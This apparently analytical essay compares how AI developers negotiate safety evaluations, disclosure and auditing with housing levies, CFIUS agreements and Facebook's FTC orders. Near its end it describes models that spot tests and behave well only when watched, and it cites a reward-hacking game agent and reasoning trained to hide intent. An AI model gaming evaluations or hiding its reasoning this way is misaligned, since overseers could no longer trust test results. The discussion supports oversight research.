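The problem of unequal skill between negotiators applies less well to AI agreements. METR and Apollo probably know more about testing models than most council officers know about the cost of building a house. They are at a greater disadvantage in legal drafting and on facts that only the developer's staff know.

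A fixed minimum may also weaken the terms that are still negotiated, as can happen when the levy and section 106 apply to the same site. The National Audit Office found that builders may try to negotiate lower section 106 obligations because they are also paying the levy. A consultant who advised both councils and builders said much the same, that a council that wants more of one has to accept less of the other. One council, however, said that the levy had made no difference to its affordable housing. If a law guaranteed an evaluator's right to publish, a developer might similarly try to make up for it by offering less time or access.

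### What does not carry over

An evaluator that gives up access to a model's activations can't say how much more likely it has become to miss a dangerous ability, whereas a council that gives up 15 affordable homes can count what it has lost. Weak safety terms can therefore look like sensible adjustments for years, until something goes wrong. It would also be hard to set a levy for safety, because there is no unit of safety to base it on.

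Even in housing, a measurable payment doesn't guarantee that homes get built. In December 2025 the government proposed letting builders of 10 to 49 homes pay cash instead of providing affordable homes. Inside Housing's *Section 106 proposals under NPPF could reduce housing provision, sector bodies warn* reports an objection from the National Housing Federation, which represents housing associations, that such payments rarely lead to new homes because councils may lack the land or expertise to build them. A developer that paid into a testing fund instead of giving access to its model would be offering a much worse substitute than the builders' cash.

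AI development also involves far fewer parties than English planning. More than 300 councils negotiate with builders, so researchers can calculate how often councils reopen agreements, and one bad agreement mostly harms one area. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. This weakens Kaplow's cost argument for fixed terms, and one bad agreement could cover the most dangerous of those models.

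A council can refuse planning permission, whereas a private evaluator usually can't stop a release. A developer's claim that it can't afford an obligation should also count for less in AI. A town may prefer ordinary homes to an empty field if a site can't support affordable ones, but if a company can't afford to test a dangerous model properly, that is a reason not to release it.

### When a fixed test expires

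A fixed condition can weaken without renegotiation if it names a test that models outgrow. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI capability, shows how quickly this can happen. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Seven months after that release, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A test with too few long tasks can't distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon, because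 both complete almost every task.

Suppose a law passed in autumn 2025 had required an outside review of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours on METR's tasks. By the following spring, METR couldn't have reliably determined whether a model was above that threshold. A developer could have skipped the review and truthfully said that no reliable measurement showed its model needed one.

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. A law with a lower threshold, such as 200 minutes, could have covered GPT-5 in January but not in March, although the model had not changed.

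METR could publish its warning and its correction as soon as they were ready, whereas a legislature would have had to amend the law. A contract is quicker to amend than a law, but a developer that does well on an old test may prefer to keep that test.

### How a rule fails when its proxy does

A legislature can't measure harm from AI in advance, so it attaches legal duties to a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies the danger. California's S.B. 53, for example, uses the amount of computation in training to help decide which developers it covers. Such a rule works as long as the proxy tracks the risk.

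*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines what happens when a rule stops serving its purpose. It takes its central idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming it would have to race to score them. The agent instead scored points by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

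Companies and governments can also follow the wording of a law or treaty while evading its purpose. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were not legally "in orbit". The two countries didn't agree on wording that covered these missiles until 1979.

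Proxies can also fail without anybody trying to evade them. In 1992 the US Congress wrote detailed rules on royalties for digital music recorders, because it expected digital tape to become the usual way of copying music at home. The rules excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court found that the law did not cover an early model because it copied music from a computer.

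The Community Infrastructure Levy has a similar weakness, since it uses added floor space as a proxy for the burden that a development puts on local services. If a warehouse of 6,000 square metres had stood on the site in the earlier example, the 100 homes would have added only 4,000 square metres. The levy would have fallen from £4 million to £1.6 million, although the same number of families would need school places. One council told Lord and colleagues that, for this reason, redevelopments of offices and warehouses were not paying enough to cover the burden they created. Under section 106, an officer could have asked for the school places directly.

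A proxy such as a computation threshold may miss a small but dangerous model and catch a large but harmless one. LawAI accepts that lawmakers often have to live with such errors, because simple rules are easier to follow and enforce. It advises relying on proxies as little as possible, reviewing them often, and stating the rule's purpose in the text. A stated purpose would help an evaluator argue that a test no longer counts, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from relying on the rule's exact words.

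### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can also loosen a commitment openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

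Anthropic's reason was competition. If it stopped alone while an equally capable rival carried on, it argued, the world would still get the dangerous model, possibly from a company with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the industry develops. This argument is serious, and supporters of fixed conditions make much the same one about rivals racing to release. It also fits Amodei's later call for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

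But it is a viability argument, much like the builder's. Anthropic was saying that it couldn't sustain the condition as long as its rivals didn't have to meet it. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company most, which is during a close race. Under the new policy, the exception therefore applies when the company would be most tempted to cut corners.

The rewrite introduced regular risk reports and published safety roadmaps, and in October Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. Outsiders may now learn more about the company's risks than they did under the old policy. That makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a danger, but doesn't commit the company to stopping when it finds one.

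Anthropic made the pledge unilaterally, so it could drop it without an evaluator's agreement. Under a negotiated condition, it would have had to persuade the other party first, as a builder that wants to provide fewer affordable homes has to persuade the council. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against letting developers write their own conditions than against negotiating them.

### Putting limits on changes

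English housing policy has recently tried to allow sensible changes to agreements between builders and councils without encouraging unjustified ones. Many builders can't find a housing association to buy the affordable homes they promised. A survey of housebuilders found about 17,400 such homes without a buyer in October 2024. If a council refuses to change the agreement, the homes may stand empty or delay the rest of the site.

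In January 2026 the government backed councils that change the type of affordable housing in these agreements, under conditions described in DMH Stallard's *Affordable Housing Delivery* (2026). The builder must have made every reasonable effort to find a buyer. It must also have listed the homes on a public clearing service by 1 June 2026, and they must be due for completion before 1 December 2027. The listing gives the council evidence that doesn't come only from the builder, and the dates prevent builders from citing a temporary problem indefinitely.

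An agreement between a developer and an evaluator could treat requests for less testing in a similar way. The developer would have to show what had changed since it signed, and any reduction would apply to only one model. The same limits would have narrowed Anthropic's exception. Before relying on it, the company would have had to show an outsider that a rival was close behind, and to do so again for each new model. This would be harder to prove than a shortage of buyers, because the rival has the best evidence of its own progress.

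## What the public can see of terms and findings

The public can't tell whether a developer cut an evaluator's testing time or removed a finding unless somebody says so. A developer can let people see the contract, the access the evaluator actually had, its findings, or what was removed before publication, and keep the others secret. In November 2026 METR announced its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

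### The contract

Evaluators rarely publish their contracts, but they sometimes describe the terms in their reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) has an appendix about its terms with Anthropic. The two had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way throughout the work.

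That permission made it harder for Anthropic to use its veto quietly, because once METR had announced the review, people would have asked why it never appeared.

Other assessments may leave no public trace, because METR protects information about its relationships with developers. Its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and METR warns them that confirming they lack access to a model can reveal information. Developers probably wouldn't trust METR with their models if it were careless with such information.

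Fixed conditions set by law are public, and negotiated terms can be too. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, US prosecutors charge a company but postpone the trial while it carries out negotiated duties, which might include paying a penalty, reforming its controls and accepting an outside monitor. If it complies, the prosecutors drop the charges. A judge has to approve the delay, so the prosecutors normally file the agreement in court, where anyone can read it.

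The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) works much more secretly. This group of federal agencies reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It can allow a purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which might limit who can see customers' data or require a government-approved security officer. Federal law makes the companies' filings confidential, and CFIUS does not normally publish the agreements. Outsiders learn about them mainly from annual reports to Congress, whose public versions give the number of agreements and describe typical measures without linking them to companies.

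CFIUS occasionally names a company that broke its agreement. In 2024 it announced that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty over unauthorised access to sensitive data. But outsiders can't look for breaches themselves without being able to read the agreement.

The CFIUS example shows that a law can require secrecy as well as disclosure. Prosecutors and companies negotiate deferred prosecution agreements, just as developers and evaluators negotiate their contracts, and the public can read those agreements because they must be filed. A legislature could require developers to file these contracts without setting their terms.

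### The access the evaluator had

METR has been fairly successful at negotiating the right to describe its access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR listed the non-public material it saw, including the full risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously.

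METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, since such training could teach a model to hide what it was doing. METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

Readers could still learn how well the answers had been checked. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations, but had managed only one such interview by the time it published. Readers can therefore give the answers less weight than if METR had interviewed many employees.

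METR had much more access for the November assessment. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about 15 interviews. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, and surveys of how much AI helped Anthropic's teams. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the detailed description of this data, so METR published a summary. METR also reported that the interviews had excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic had withheld relevant information in a few cases.

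Negotiation has therefore produced good access statements from METR, which Anthropic has wanted to keep working with, but less from government testers. NIST has described CAISI's access only in general terms, not test by test.

### What the developer removed

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its 2025 risk report. METR considered what kind of information was redacted, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether Anthropic had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the redactions affected METR's disagreements with the report.

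The 2025 redactions were small and covered details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, along with the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR found them justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power between the two models. The estimate stayed secret, but readers now knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

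In March 2026 METR applied the same tests to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. METR judged that disclosing the passages would put Anthropic at some disadvantage without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, except for part of one passage, which it thought Anthropic could have published with little harm to itself.

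These corrections are minor, but only someone who had read the hidden text could have made them. They also give the developer a reason to choose honest labels next time.

A developer can also keep evidence secret by leaving it out of a report instead of redacting it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to discuss. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and a staff survey, so a reader who saw no redactions might have wrongly concluded that the report was complete. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

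The public and private versions of the August 2026 risk report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a description of its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two.

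The table compares three reviews and the November assessment, which was a separate project.

| METR's work | Non-public evidence | What Anthropic kept from the public | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025 review** | Full report, internal review, test data, checklist answers | Small, marked passages in Anthropic's report | Justified on balance |
| **March 2026 review** | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five marked passages in Anthropic's report | Mostly justified; part of one could be public |
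| **May 2026 review** | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | Evidence that Anthropic left out of its report | METR didn't assess the omissions |
| **November 2026 assessment** | Data on models, training and research; about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The public must rely on METR more than is ideal |

### When secrecy is justified

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Both are reasonable. A biosecurity report could disclose that a model helps with a dangerous step in making a pathogen and leave out the details of that step. If a developer published exactly how it filters training data, rivals could copy years of work.

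Security is another good reason to withhold some findings. In its March 2026 test of Anthropic's monitoring systems, METR found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing them before Anthropic had fixed them would have helped anyone trying to evade the monitors. Evaluators who hold such secrets can become targets too. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

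For the November assessment, Anthropic argued that disclosure could make AI more dangerous. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work".

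The argument fits Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. It also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, and McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as another reason. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped others go faster and how much was only valuable to Anthropic.

### How a redaction statement helps

Suppose an evaluator's report describes ten incidents, three of them alarming, and the developer removes those three because they would reveal how its monitors work. Someone who reads about the other seven may conclude that nothing serious happened. If the evaluator adds that three incidents are missing and that its conclusion depends on them, the reader knows that the other seven aren't a fair sample. If the evaluator says the missing incidents didn't affect its conclusion, the reader can put more weight on the rest.

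METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states in one sentence that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so. The November assessment needed more explanation, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

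A redaction statement works best when the missing evidence made little difference, because otherwise readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty, as they did in November. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion. METR added that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this serious (the passage appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

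### The findings

METR's terms with Anthropic have become more favourable to publication. Anthropic still had a general veto in March and May 2026, and METR said each time that it hoped to limit the company's control to redactions. The October agreement dropped the veto, as Reuters reported. A law that copied the March terms might have kept the veto for years.

METR published serious criticism even under the veto. Anthropic had claimed that none of the 16 employees in its survey thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR learned privately that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) reported the error in May and called the evidence in the risk report inadequate. It still agreed, based on other evidence that included its own tests, that the risk was very low.

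METR also published two versions of that review. One assessed the risk report as it stood, and the other took account of the corrections METR expected from Anthropic, so readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded. In the 2025 review, METR disclosed only that the number of significant issues had fallen from six to three between drafts.

In November, METR could state its main conclusions freely, although Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It could also publish an estimate of 1.9 times, based on benchmark scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

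McCandlish said this work began well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The heavy redactions are therefore not evidence of how METR's October agreement, which allows only narrowly defined redactions, will work in practice.

Governments publish less about the tests they run under agreements with developers. In late 2024 the US institute that became CAISI and its British counterpart published joint reports on a Claude model and on OpenAI's o1. But NIST's May 2026 announcement about CAISI's testing included no results for individual models. Some findings may be classified. A developer that expected bad publicity could also refuse to take part next time, so CAISI may have to withhold results to get access.

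### HSBC's monitor

Even a public agreement enforced by prosecutors may lead to secret findings. In December 2012 the US government charged the bank HSBC with failing to maintain effective controls against money laundering and with breaking sanctions. HSBC signed a deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay about $1.9 billion in forfeiture and penalties and to accept a monitor. The agreement was public, but the monitor reported to the government and the bank.

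In 2015 Judge John Gleeson, who had approved the agreement, asked to see one of the monitor's annual reports, and the government filed it under seal. Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC customer with a complaint about his mortgage, then wrote to the judge asking for access. The government and HSBC objected, warning among other things that the report could show criminals where the bank's controls were weak and that employees would be less candid with the monitor. Gleeson thought redactions could deal with such problems, and in January 2016 he ordered the release of a redacted version.

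In July 2017, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the district court's decision to unseal the monitor's report in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA*. The public has a presumptive right to read judicial documents, meaning those relevant to a court's work. The appeals court held that judges have no general duty to supervise how the parties carry out a deferred prosecution agreement unless there are signs of misconduct. The report was therefore not a judicial document, even though it was in the court's files. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed with the result but suggested that Congress consider giving courts a larger role.

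The Second Circuit decided that the right to read judicial documents did not cover the report, however useful the report might have been. It did not find that secrecy was better for the public. People who want to read an AI evaluator's findings are in a weaker position than Moore was, because no judge approves these contracts or has the findings on file. The public has no obvious claim to the report unless the contract gives the evaluator a right to publish or a law requires publication.

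### Disclosures that a law could require

A legislature could require several disclosures without deciding what an evaluator should test or how:

1. The developer announces each outside assessment, so that it can't bury one it dislikes.
2. It publishes the clauses on access, publication, redaction and payment.
3. The evaluator lists the access it requested and didn't get.
4. The published report marks every redaction and gives a reason from a standard list.
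5. The evaluator states whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence, or on evidence that the developer never included in its own report.

METR has already done most of this in some form, so these duties are practical. They would help most with evaluators that have less bargaining power than METR and with tests that developers don't mention.

Announcing an assessment could reveal a secret product launch, so the law could let developers delay the announcement until they release the model, with a deadline of perhaps six months for models they use only internally. It would also need an exception for classified work, though even CFIUS publishes totals for the cases it reviews.

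The amount of evidence to publish is much harder to fix in advance. A rule requiring publication of all the evidence behind a conclusion would have exposed what Anthropic feared would help its rivals go faster. A rule letting developers withhold anything "commercially sensitive" would have changed nothing in November. thezvi has backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long. This would let someone other than METR and Anthropic judge the evidence without giving it to every competitor.

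## Whether a third party can check that conditions were met

If Congress did obtain METR's full report, it would see METR's evidence about Anthropic's research, but it might still be unable to tell whether Anthropic had met its safety conditions. Many such conditions are worded in a way that leaves an auditor nothing to test. Facebook's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had wording of this kind, and Facebook passed outside assessments under it for years.

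### What an auditor needs

Suppose a contract obliges a developer to keep its monitors running whenever it tests a model's hacking ability. A third party can check this if four things are in place:

- **A criterion:** the contract specifies which monitors must run and how long an interruption has to be to count as a breach.
- **Evidence:** the monitors produce logs, and the developer keeps them.
- **Authority:** the auditor may read the logs, and doesn't have to settle for a manager's summary.
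- **A consequence:** if the logs show a gap, the developer has to repeat the test or pay a penalty.

Negotiated conditions can lack a clear criterion, accessible evidence, a way to question staff independently, or a remedy. "Reasonable access" has no criterion, and evidence of why OpenAI withheld something from Apollo would be hard to find. Apollo can't question an unapproved engineer without involving OpenAI. SecureBio got no remedy for its lost day with Astra.

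Fixed conditions have the same gaps. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which hardly gives a third party a criterion to check. California's threshold depends on how much computation was used in training, and developers often keep those records private. California's S.B. 53 gives no outside auditor authority to examine a developer, and breaking the White House Accord has no legal consequence.

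### Facebook's 2012 order

Facebook settled with the FTC without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required it to maintain a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. Facebook also had to obtain assessments from an independent professional for twenty years. The first covered 180 days, and each later one covered two years. The assessor had to certify that the privacy controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance".

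Facebook settled with the FTC individually, but the FTC had already used the central clause of Facebook's order in an order against Google. Facebook's order made the company responsible for obtaining the assessments but doesn't mention payment. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, and their contract was still unpublished in 2018.

PwC (2018) examined a statement by Facebook's management about its privacy programme over the two years to 11 February 2017. PwC concluded that the controls were effective, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The *Complaint* (2019) filed by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, alleges that by December 2015, ten months into that period, Facebook knew that a researcher had improperly sold information about tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.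 The redacted assessment leaves it unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

### Why the assessments could pass

Facebook largely wrote the criterion it was assessed against. The phrase "reasonably designed" had to be defined before anyone could test it, and PwC recorded that Facebook's management had developed "company-specific criteria" for the purpose. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Google's assessments covered seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. A company could meet all seven and still share data that its users thought was private.

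The assessors also relied heavily on what management told them. Gray, who had worked at the FTC, illustrated the weakness with passwords. A reviewer who only checks that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords would not discover that the system accepts weak ones, but a reviewer who tries to set up an account with a weak password would.

Facebook's control over outside apps had this weakness, according to the complaint the Justice Department (2019) filed for the FTC. Facebook used an automated tool to check that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but didn't read the policy to see whether it met Facebook's rules. An assessor who checked only whether the tool existed and ran would have missed this problem.

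The complaint also alleges that Facebook punished app developers less severely or more slowly if they were financially valuable to it, and that it didn't tell its assessor, PwC. Facebook neither admitted nor denied these allegations. If they are true, PwC might have found the practice by comparing how Facebook treated large and small developers for the same offence, but it would have needed a reason to make that comparison.

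The government could seek civil penalties for a violation of the order without proving that the violation had harmed consumers, but someone had to discover it first. Facebook had to send the FTC only the first assessment, and it kept the later ones unless the FTC asked for them. The FTC could also request the materials behind an assessment, and any documents that cast doubt on Facebook's compliance.

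In Google's case, journalists found the problem first. PwC reported in 2012 that Google maintained a comprehensive privacy programme, but the FTC sued the company after The Wall Street Journal revealed that Google had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when the agency made these settlements, later said of the assessment terms that "we probably would write them differently" (quoted in MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*).

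The wording of the 2012 order doesn't explain everything, because PwC faulted Facebook under the same order in its next report, for the two years to February 2019. PwC couldn't complete the work, but wrote that it would have concluded that the controls weren't effective enough. A determined assessor could evidently fail Facebook under that wording, but PwC did so only after the Cambridge Analytica affair was public and the FTC was investigating, when others had already shown it where to look.

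### What the 2019 order changed

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much more detailed order, which took effect in April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) is still a settlement with one company, but it gives an assessor far more specific requirements to check.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval of the assessor** | FTC | FTC, with the same right for the Justice Department, and a committee of independent directors |
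| **Removal of the assessor by Facebook** | No stated limit | Needs a majority of that committee |
| **Basis for findings** | Generally accepted professional standards | Specific evidence, which the assessor must list and justify; management's statements can't be the main basis |
| **What Facebook must tell the assessor** | Not stated | All material facts |
| **Reports to the FTC** | First one automatically, others on request | All of them, within ten days of completion |
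| **Certification by executives** | None | Every quarter and every year |

The FTC had the power to approve the assessor from the start, so that power alone wasn't enough. The bigger change was that the assessor now had to look for gaps in the programme and meet the independent directors every quarter without management present.

The new order also replaced some of the vague wording with criteria. For example, Facebook must base its punishment of app developers solely on the violation, the developer's conduct and history, and the law. An assessor can test this by sampling cases and checking whether valuable partners got better treatment.

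Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its compliance officers have to certify that the company follows the FTC's order and that it isn't aware of any material breach it hasn't corrected or disclosed. The FTC warned that a false certification can bring individual civil and criminal penalties. But the order entitles Zuckerberg to rely on his own knowledge, internal reports and certifications from his staff, so he could honestly sign a false statement if nobody had told him about the problem.

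The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti (2021), delivered its first report in June 2021 and identified gaps and weaknesses. The FTC cited them in May 2023 when it accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully. In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta denied violating the agreement, called the action a "political stunt" and objected that the assessment covered only the first six months of a twenty-year order. The objection has some merit, because a first assessment of a new programme should find gaps. But PwC's reports before the scandal had given the FTC nothing comparable to act on.

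Consequences have been slow to follow. The FTC wanted to reopen and tighten the order, and Meta sued to stop the proceedings. The two sides were still in court over this in April 2026, almost five years after Protiviti's report, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). An AI developer would have replaced its models several times in that period.

Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* describes a proposed FTC term that would act much faster. Meta couldn't release new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. A bad finding would therefore block releases from the day the assessor reached it, but a gap in one part of the programme could also hold up a harmless, unrelated product.

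The public still can't check much for itself. In *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Swift (2021) found that Protiviti's report was so heavily redacted that an outsider couldn't judge whether Facebook was fully complying.

### Four AI conditions as written

Many AI conditions resemble the 2012 order more than the 2019 one. The table applies the four requirements to a duty in state law, a term of OpenAI's memorandum with California, a promise from the two leading developers, and a typical limit on a test score.

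| Condition | Criterion | Evidence | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow your own safety plan (S.B. 53)** | Whatever the developer wrote | Internal records | Attorney general; no outside auditor required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **A board committee can halt a release** | The power must exist; no rule on when to use it | Contract and committee minutes | Attorney general | Court action |
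| **"Employee-level access"** | Undefined | Permissions and access logs | Depends on the contract | Usually public criticism |
| **Score below a set number on a test** | Clear, if the rule fixes how to run the test | Test results | Anyone with enough access to the model | Depends on the rule |

A developer that writes its own safety plan sets the standard it has to meet. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, gives an example from version 1.1 of Meta's framework, which rated a model's risk as high if it gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario, and as moderate if it didn't. Two auditors could agree that a model saved an attacker two weeks of work but disagree about whether that was significant. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set the measures and criteria themselves, not just confirm the ones a company has selected.

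An auditor can confirm that the committee has the power to halt a release, but not that the committee used it when it should have. The memorandum could have required a recorded vote whenever a member of OpenAI's safety staff objected to a release in writing. An auditor could then have compared the objections with the votes, and the committee would still have been free to approve the model.

The phrase "employee-level access" has already caused confusion. In September NPR reported that Accenture's embedded evaluators would have employee-like access at Anthropic. By mid-October Anthropic was describing every partnership except METR's as more limited. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic fell short of what it had announced, because it hadn't defined the phrase in September.

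A numerical threshold means little unless the test procedure is also fixed. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, it will solve about 30 percent of the tasks with one attempt each and about 83 percent with five. A developer subject to a 50 percent limit could therefore pass or fail depending on how many attempts the rule allows.

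### Rewriting "employee-level access"

Take a contract that says, "The developer will give the evaluator employee-level access." An auditable version might read as follows:

> During the assessment, each evaluator can open every internal system that the developer's risk assessment team can open, except those listed in the annex. Every Monday, the developer gives an independent auditor a list of both groups' permissions, and the auditor may check it against the access logs. The assessment lasts one day longer for each day that an evaluator lacks a permission that the team has. The developer will not release the model before the assessment ends.

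The auditor can check the permissions and logs against the criterion the risk assessment team provides, without asking the evaluator or the developer's managers for their opinion of the access. If an evaluator lacks a permission for three days of a six-week assessment, the assessment lasts three days longer and the release has to wait.

The developer loses some flexibility that it might reasonably want. If it suspected an attacker had stolen an evaluator's password, it would have to choose between leaving the account open and delaying the release. The contract could allow an exception for security emergencies, but then someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency. A limit of, say, 48 hours per suspension would make the exception harder to abuse.

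The evaluator also loses something, because the vague promise might have covered a system that the risk assessment team never uses but that turns out to matter. Under the new wording, the developer can refuse to open that system and still comply fully. Before the assessment begins, the developer could even move sensitive work to systems the team can't access, and the two lists of permissions would still match.

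Lists of permissions also miss much of what makes someone an insider, such as hearing about problems over lunch and being invited to meetings. Anthropic's rule that staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague covers some of this, although it would be very hard to audit. A good contract would therefore keep a vague promise like this alongside the precise list. The auditor could enforce the list, and the evaluator could appeal to the promise when the list left something out.

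### When a model passes and is still unsafe

PwC could have found Facebook's problems by examining the company's records more closely. An auditor of an AI model can have complete records of a test and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

Evaluators are increasingly worried that models recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. In an open statement that NPR quoted in September 2026, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe they are unobserved.

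Suppose a rule says that a model may attempt a forbidden action in no more than 1 percent of test scenarios. An evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios. The model recognises 900 of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 100 it misbehaves five times, so its measured violation rate is 0.5 percent and it passes. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, it would misbehave 5 percent of the time, ten times the measured rate. The problem goes undetected even though the rule has a criterion, evidence, an auditor with full access and perhaps a heavy penalty.

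The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the test setting. But he sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety.

An auditor can partly avoid the problem by examining what a model did in ordinary work. Apollo will do this at OpenAI when it assesses whether models attempted subversion during internal use. However, the auditor then depends on the developer's monitors, which may miss things or, as in the Hugging Face attack, not be running. A new model also has no record of ordinary work until someone uses it.

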